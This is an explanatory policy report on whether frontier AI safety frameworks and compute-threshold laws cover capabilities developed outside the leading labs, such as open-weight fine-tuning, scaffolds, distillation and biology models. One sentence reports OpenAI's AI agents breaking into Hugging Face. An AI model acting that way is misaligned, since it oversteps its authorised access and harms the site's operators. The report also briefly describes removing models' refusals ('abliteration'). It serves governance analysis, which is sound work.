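# Can AI safety frameworks anticipate capabilities developed outside the leading labs?

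## What safety frameworks assess, and who works outside them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published an early version of its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had written one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

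Each company applies its framework to its own models. The companies with the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly offer closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service or a licensed host's. But dangerous capabilities can also come from an outside actor, meaning anyone outside these few leading closed-model developers who develops or extends AI capabilities. It is an open question how much anyone can learn about that outside work from the leading labs' tests, and how early.

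### How a framework works

A developer starts with the harms it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. METR found three risk areas in most of the policies: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. Many developers treat biological weapons together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model that could do an expert AI researcher's work would speed up AI development as a whole, including the development of dangerous capabilities. Some developers add large-scale persuasion, or a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running.

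For each area, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can engineer or synthesize a threat from start to finish using connected laboratory equipment, with no human involved.

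OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model can still meet the High threshold even if another developer has since released an equally capable one. Meta, by contrast, defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which seems to make the result depend on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Some frameworks also contain an adjustment clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards because of what another developer has released. These definitions change over time, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, a month after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models.

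Lawmakers have tended to use a cruder measure, the compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a legal duty applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set its reporting duty at 10²⁶. Thresholds are attractive because regulators can apply them without testing the model, but compute is only a proxy for what the model can do.

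Developers need tests to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In a pre-deployment assessment, a developer tests a model and judges its risks before releasing it. For example, Anthropic's biology tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, included trials of how much access to the model helped novices, a check of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of laboratory questions.

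Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or extra training. If they put in too little effort, the model will score below what a determined user could get from it and will seem further from the threshold than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to full elicitation. Developers also differ in how often they test and how much room they leave between a worrying score and the threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad scientific review of the evidence on AI risks.

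If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must guard its weights more closely and restrict what users can get the model to do. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. METR found safeguards on use in all twelve policies, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

OpenAI went through this sequence with Astra, its flagship model of 2026. The company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack, then ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level and, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This conclusion triggered stronger safeguards.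 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that every such model goes from research in sealed-off environments to use by employees and then to release, with a safety review before each move. The company also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet OpenAI's safety standards.

All of this depends on who has the model. OpenAI could test Astra because it had the model, and it could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody else had a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that both the frameworks and the compute laws set duties for developers as capability rises but contain little about who else may obtain the capability.

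### Five routes outside the leading labs

Much outside work begins with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The filters and monitoring on a developer's own service do not apply to downloaded copies, and the developer cannot take back the weights once it has published them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts the people who can use such a model into four tiers. The lowest tier is ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. The higher tiers are, in ascending order, skilled developers with a single machine's worth of computing power, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's.

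The most direct and most expensive way to develop a dangerous capability is to train one's own general model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in autumn 2026, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data to weaken the model's hacking ability. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified either figure. If they are right, the precautions reduced the model's skill somewhat but still left it ahead of its predecessor.

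Other developers start with a base model that someone else trained and train it further, which is called post-training. This includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable an outsider could make it this way. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and in cybersecurity, using hacking contests. Even after this training, gpt-oss fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold for biology.

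Another kind of modification, which practitioners call abliteration, takes fewer resources because it only removes the model's refusals and adds no skill. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated" in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The four tiers interact here. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for everyone else, so ordinary users don't have to do it themselves.

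A system can also gain a capability without any new training, through changes to its scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model (tools, memory, several cooperating agents) that turns it into a working system. Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Someone can still attach a search tool that supplies the missing documents while the model is running, and Tse and colleagues warn that the model may then use them well. A test of the model alone would miss this. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature for much the same reason, since a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other software it works with.

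Specialised models need not resemble chatbots. A laboratory might, for instance, train a biological design tool on protein sequences so that it proposes new proteins. The Emirati developer G42, one of the few to include such tools in its framework, conceded there that less research exists on how to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The leading labs mostly test general models that answer questions and write code, so the results probably reveal little about a protein model.

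The remaining route is to copy an existing model, through distillation or theft. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. For example, a company might buy ordinary access to a closed model, give it many programming problems, and train a smaller model on the answers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites fear of distillation as one reason the leading labs keep even their older models closed, and reports that they want an exemption from US antitrust law so that they can cooperate against it. An intruder who steals the weights gets the whole model, and eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include measures against such theft. A leading lab's own assessment should be most informative for this route, because the lab has tested the original, though a distilled copy may be weaker than its source in ways that nobody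 has measured. A company may well combine routes by distilling a closed model, post-training the result and then putting a scaffold around it.

### Coverage, timing and surprise

"Can the frameworks anticipate outside work?" is too broad to answer as it stands. The available evidence bears on three narrower questions.

Coverage depends on whether anyone assesses the actor or the model before release. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. It is easy to read too much into these figures, because the companies may have run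 tests in private, SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and the count presumably includes many models too weak to be a concern. More tellingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

Some developers outside the leading labs also have their models assessed. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab described how it had assessed its open-weight model Inkling. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its own most capable weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company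 will test models it is considering for release with its online service's safeguards switched off, because other people could run them that way. Coverage therefore has to be checked for each developer, and the original developer's tests may not be enough for modified copies.

The question of timing is whether a leading lab's own assessment gives warning of the capabilities outsiders will have, and how much warning. This is usually measured by the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the capability gap between closed and open-weight models as considerably narrower than it used to be.

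However, the lag differs from the amount of warning outsiders get. Suppose a lab announces in January that a model has crossed a threshold and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The lag is six months, but outsiders have had eight months' notice. If the lab had announced its finding only in May, the lag would still be six months, but outsiders would have had four months' notice. The value of an assessment to outsiders therefore depends partly on when the lab publishes it and whether it publishes enough for them to act on.

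The remaining problem is surprise, where a capability appears in a form, or at a level, that nobody tested for. A leading lab that tracks outside developers through general rankings could miss a model that is mediocre overall but very good at one dangerous thing. DeepSeek's policy allows for this by classifying a model separately in each risk area, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes. Surprise about level has more to do with elicitation. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary question-and-answer tests establish only a lower bound on the worst an open-weight model can do. They say developers should attack their own models, for example by malicious fine-tuning, to learn what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights.

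### Two senses of "anticipate"

For a safety framework, anticipating a capability can mean predicting that this kind of capability will spread. For example, if the best closed models can now find and exploit unknown software flaws, other models will probably follow. It can also mean identifying the particular model that has the capability before its developer releases it or before copies circulate.

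Predicting a capability doesn't require access to anyone else's model, and a prediction can be useful even if it doesn't say who will develop the capability or when. It can prompt a software company to repair its systems sooner, or a government to require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Prediction is also close to what the frameworks were meant to do. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists preparing for capabilities that have not yet emerged among the frameworks' distinctive tasks. Catching a model before release is much harder, because somebody has to have access to the model, test it well, and be able to stop or delay its release.

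OpenAI already tracked cyberattack as a risk area, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. This could be read as a sign that hacking ability would keep rising in other developers' models too. Within about two months Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by its own account was better at hacking than its predecessor even after the precautions. But OpenAI's framework made nobody responsible for testing Moonshot's model, and the public learned its score of 81.0% because Moonshot chose to measure and publish it. Moonshot's test does not measure whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold, so the score does not establish that K3.1 Pro was dangerous in OpenAI's sense. No assessment of Astra, however thorough, could have settled that question either.

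## Which developers and models the frameworks and laws cover

OpenAI's framework assigned no one to test Moonshot's model because it covers OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are written the same way, although all three companies left themselves some room to respond to what other developers do. Laws can cover developers that have not adopted a voluntary framework, but the main ones apply only above a certain amount of training compute, sometimes combined with a revenue test. Many developers outside the leading labs fall below these thresholds.

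### What makes a leading lab run its tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold the company has not already dealt with. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and it can also cover a change in how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI tests models during development and before release. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.

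OpenAI tests only for certain dangers. It measures and prepares safeguards for areas it calls Tracked Categories, each of which must meet five conditions. The path to harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to undo, and it must be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. The measurement condition probably matters most for work outside the company. A danger that OpenAI cannot yet test for stays off the list, so the company's results won't show it. Autonomous replication, for example, is only a Research Category, an area where OpenAI is still working out the threat.

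Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses those greater risks.

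This last rule could warn outsiders before a model's release, which is rare in these policies. But it covers only sabotage and automated research. If Anthropic found that an unreleased model could help design a biological weapon, the rule would not require it to tell the public until the model was released. Even for automated research, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to be confident that its models had not crossed its threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

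Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR included in its December 2025 comparison, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The company regularly evaluates its most powerful models to check whether they are approaching these levels.

Like OpenAI with its 2021 baseline, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure at least some capabilities against a fixed point in the past. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a baseline with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons assistance uses one without generative AI. An outside release doesn't change these thresholds, though it can still affect which safeguards a lab applies.

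### Whether a lab must look at anyone else's models

None of the three frameworks requires its developer to routinely test other companies' models. Anthropic's policy describes outsiders mostly as people who might misuse or steal an Anthropic model. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that using its products or stealing its weights will not make attackers significantly more dangerous. This argument does not cover someone who causes a catastrophe with another developer's model.

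Anthropic must examine its competitors in one situation, when it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk but argues that it can go ahead because its own models add relatively little to the risk that other models already pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. It must then publish what it knows about how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

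That is a duty to report what Anthropic knows, and the company could meet it without testing competitors' models. The policy also doesn't define "relevant competitors". The term would presumably include a large Chinese developer, but probably not a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model.

European rules come closer to a general duty for developers to track AI progress outside their own companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to gather information from sources other than their own model, such as market analyses of what other available models can do and forecasts of general trends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company meets European and Californian law, accordingly lists external research, literature reviews and market analyses among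 its sources.

A developer has a lot of freedom in how it does this. A literature review would be much cheaper than testing a rival's model, but could easily miss a capability that testing would find. A market analysis looks at models already on the market, so it can't catch them before release.

The Code requires some foresight, but only about the developer's own model. METR quotes a rule that each signatory must define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI's document treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. This allows for outside builders, at least implicitly, since people outside OpenAI can also improve scaffolds.

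### How the adjustment clauses work

OpenAI has the clearest adjustment clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

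Suppose that in June a developer publishes the weights of a model that can automate serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI's staff confirm this in August. The clause then allows OpenAI to relax its requirements for its own models in that area, but by then people have had the weights for two months. The clause governs what OpenAI owes the public after another developer has raised the risk. It doesn't require OpenAI to anticipate such a model, and invoking it doesn't make the released model safer.

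It also refers to "another frontier AI developer". Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore trigger it, but a small group that turns a mediocre open-weight model into a very good hacking system probably could not, even if the effect on the public were the same.

Google DeepMind similarly says, in more general terms, that whether it adopts its recommended safeguards may depend on what other developers do. It recommends them for the whole industry, reasoning that they protect society only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection.

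Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite therefore rests on a very general prediction about other developers.

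The current version also lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment for Anthropic:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
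| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments can raise Anthropic's safeguards, whereas OpenAI's clause can only lower OpenAI's. The top two also depend on what competitors will "soon" develop, so Anthropic would have to forecast, but the policy gives no method for doing so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. If it can't tell, neither commitment to delay applies, although the company says it may still pause for other reasons. "Highly capable" here covers only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, so an outside model that was dangerous only in biology or hacking would not count.

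### How twelve frameworks scored

The three leading labs might be unusual, so a comparison of more companies is useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

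Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best of the twelve on each criterion, so the companies could triple the median by adopting one another's best practices. This would help most with governance, where the best practices together reach 75% against a median of 20%. It would help least with analysing and evaluating risk, where they reach only 39%.

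The result most relevant to outside capabilities is that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has identified yet. One way to look for them is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms. The frameworks mostly cover set categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattack. If a new kind of danger appeared in a lab's own model, the lab might not notice it, and then it could hardly warn anyone that other developers' models would soon have it too.

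Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could gradually weaken standards across companies. For example, one company could relax a safeguard because of another developer's release, and other companies could then include its next model in the baseline for judging their own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this, but only for OpenAI.

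Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so the scores are not grades for safety. They also regard low scores as natural, because they are comparing a young field with industries that have decades of practice. Several of the documents have changed since the assessment, Anthropic's most of all.

### Open-weight developers and the Chinese frameworks

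Some of the twelve companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, publish weights as well as running closed services. None of the twelve is Chinese. Most of the companies that had not kept the Seoul promise by December 2025 were open-weight developers. Eight of the twenty signatories were absent from METR's list that month, and six of those eight release open-weight models: IBM, the French company Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax.

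Z.ai signed in May 2024, under its earlier name Zhipu. More than two years later, it released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting. According to the same article, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. Since then, Z.ai staff have helped Concordia AI write a framework for open-weight models, and outside partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before its release. DeepSeek has also recently set conditions for publishing its most capable weights.

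The most developed Chinese framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where ordinary release and monitoring are enough. The developer should release a model between the two lines only with stronger safeguards, and should suspend development or deployment of a model above the red line.

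The Shanghai laboratory then applied the framework to models it had not built. Its technical report from the same month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested recent open-weight and closed models from Chinese and American companies. None crossed any red line or the yellow line for cyberattack, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

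The leading labs' policies lack direct testing of other developers' models. One laboratory's team ran the same tests on many developers' models, so it could see how outside models performed instead of inferring this from its own. However, it tested them after their release, and the results are now old. The laboratory also cannot stop another developer from releasing a model.

People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and includes specialised models and multi-agent systems. This definition fits the five outside routes much better than those in most laws. The document also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where harm could be widespread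 and hard to reverse. But it doesn't commit any of these companies to anything. Its survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in an area that includes governing open-source AI.

### Compute and revenue tests in law

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Unlike a company writing its own framework, a legislature has to define exactly whom it is regulating.

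Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU AI Act places the strictest duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities justify it.

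DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, but the presumption didn't apply to it. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

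The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing certain technical documents, unless the model has systemic risk. Large open-weight models therefore have the same safety duties as closed ones. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, provided it puts the model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading the weights to a public repository as one way of doing that.

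Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. The rule is based on compute rather than on what the modification does, so someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original training compute and not take on these duties.

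California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer and must publish certain information when releasing the model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

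SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute together with the compute used in the original training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting its work into stages. The wording is less clear about someone else who downloads a model already above the threshold and fine-tunes it slightly. That person has arguably trained a frontier model, but it seems unlikely that the legislature meant to regulate everyone who does this.

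New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, unusually, models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This would have directly addressed one way that capabilities develop outside the leading labs. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, with the same compute threshold and a revenue threshold of $500 million.

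Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, CIO Dive described it as requiring much of the same oversight as California and Colorado, plus third-party audits of model safety. The audits could make companies' published assessments more trustworthy, but they would not extend the bill's coverage to more companies.

### The American voluntary arrangements

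The US federal government has relied on cooperation. In 2026, the White House set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported that the review did not cover open models at the time. If so, it left out the models whose developers cannot add a filter or withdraw access after release.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It may improve how these companies police themselves, but all six already had safety frameworks, so it does not increase the number of developers with a published policy.

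### Four outside developers under each rule

Four invented cases show how the rules work together.

- A Chinese company trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, publishes the weights worldwide and has revenue of $400 million a year.
- A fine-tuner spends $50,000 on rented computing to make that model better at hacking, then publishes the result.
- A programmer working alone builds a scaffold in which several copies of an existing model search for software flaws together. She trains nothing.
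- A university biology laboratory trains a model on protein sequences to design new proteins.

| Rule | Chinese developer | Fine-tuner | Scaffold builder | Biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs' frameworks | Not covered: another company's model | Not covered | Not covered, though a lab may test similar scaffolds on its own model | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Covered: above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered: far below a third of the original compute | Not covered: trains no model | Not covered: not a general-purpose model |
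| California's SB 53 | Not covered: below 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered: the total is still below 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered: trains no model | Not covered: not a model of general use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not covered: below 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US voluntary review | Reportedly not covered: open weights | Reportedly not covered: open weights | Not covered: no frontier model of her own | Not covered: no frontier model |
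| White House accord | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

The table shows only one case as covered, the Chinese developer in Europe. If Illinois has adopted California's compute threshold, adding Illinois to the table would not change that.

The fine-tuner falls far below the threshold in the European rule on modification, which is a third of the original model's compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP in this case. At $2.50 an hour for a high-end chip, her $50,000 buys 20,000 hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the threshold is more than 300 times as much. At these prices, she would have to spend about $17 million before the rule applied to her.

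The Chinese developer's duties depend on its training compute and revenue, not on its model's capabilities. If it uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its next model, it becomes a frontier developer under California law and must publish information and report incidents. It still needn't write a safety framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. If its revenue then rises to $600 million, it must write one, though California might struggle to enforce this against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

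The biology laboratory would not be covered, whatever the size of its model, because the American and European definitions both require a model of general use. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models, but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The same rough calculation puts its training at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some twenty times the revoked threshold for biological models.

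### Whether the narrow coverage is justified

There are reasonable arguments for narrow coverage. Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities needs specialists and sometimes laboratory trials. Large companies could absorb the cost of required testing, but it could drive small developers and universities out of the field. Regulators also have few staff, so if the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, it makes sense to watch only a handful of companies. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also aim to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

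The cost argument is convincing for people who fine-tune models or build scaffolds, because a proper biology assessment could easily cost more than an entire $50,000 project. Regulators also could not review each of the thousands of modified models already on Hugging Face, and many of the people who made them are anonymous.

The argument is much weaker for the revenue tests. At the same chip prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $170 million, though more efficient methods would lower this and failed runs and salaries would raise it. A company that can pay that much is not small in any ordinary sense, and writing a safety framework would add little to its costs. The compute threshold already excludes small developers, so the revenue tests only exempt companies with a lot of investors' money and few sales. Low revenue doesn't make those companies' models less dangerous.

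The argument about attention has a different weakness, because it assumes that the largest models can represent the rest. That is plausible for general models that other developers will match later, though a fixed compute threshold covers less of the danger as training takes less compute. The assumption fits the protein model poorly, and the revoked executive order shows that rules can at least set a lower threshold for biology.

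OpenAI has argued that talks on international standards need to include both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The leading labs have a commercial interest in wider rules, which would impose costs on their competitors. But the evidence in the table supports including large open-weight developers, whatever OpenAI's motives. These developers can afford to run tests, there are few enough of them to monitor, and many fine-tuners build on each of their releases.

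Putting the duty on them would also solve part of the fine-tuner problem. A developer can try out harmful modifications on its own model before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn something about what a $50,000 project might achieve. The fine-tuner would need no licence or testing programme. This wouldn't help with the biology laboratory, which didn't start from anyone else's model, and would only partly help with the scaffold builder, whose methods may not exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

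## Why leading developers might see dangerous capabilities first

Watching only the largest developers makes sense if dangerous capabilities appear in their models before anyone else's. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made the main theoretical case for this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argued that whoever spends the most on training compute will tend to reach a new capability first, and that other developers will reach it later as training gets cheaper. If they are right, a leading lab's assessment of its own model gives early evidence of the capabilities outside actors will have later.

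### How cheaper training affects large and small developers

Pilz and colleagues model how a developer's spending on training translates into performance. In a simplified version of their notation, an investment i buys a compute budget of b = h(i) operations, where h depends on hardware prices. That budget yields a model with performance p = a(b), where a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

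As the cost of training a given model falls, some developers who couldn't afford it last year can afford it this year. A company with a large budget gets the same savings and can use them to train a better model than last year's. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose a model must reach a certain level of performance before it can automate a particular cyberattack. The biggest spender reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford.

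This version of the argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is true. The leaders' advantage grows because they keep spending more and keep many of their discoveries secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. But outsiders can use published weights, theft or distillation to get capabilities they could never afford to develop.

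The lead also shrinks on tasks where performance has an upper limit. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves it almost not at all. A dangerous task could have a similar limit. If a model already gave a novice all the help with a known pathogen that written advice can give, a better model would add little, and slower developers would catch up on that task.

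AI could also widen the gap by doing AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes more efficient. If this happened inside a few labs, their unreleased models might move far ahead of everyone else's, and outsiders would depend even more on what those labs chose to publish.

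### What has to be true for the warning to work

A leading lab could develop a dangerous capability first without warning anyone. The public can use leading labs' assessments to predict which capabilities outside actors will have only if those labs have the most compute, test for the right dangers and publish their findings in time. Outside models must also have roughly the same mix of abilities as the leading labs' models.

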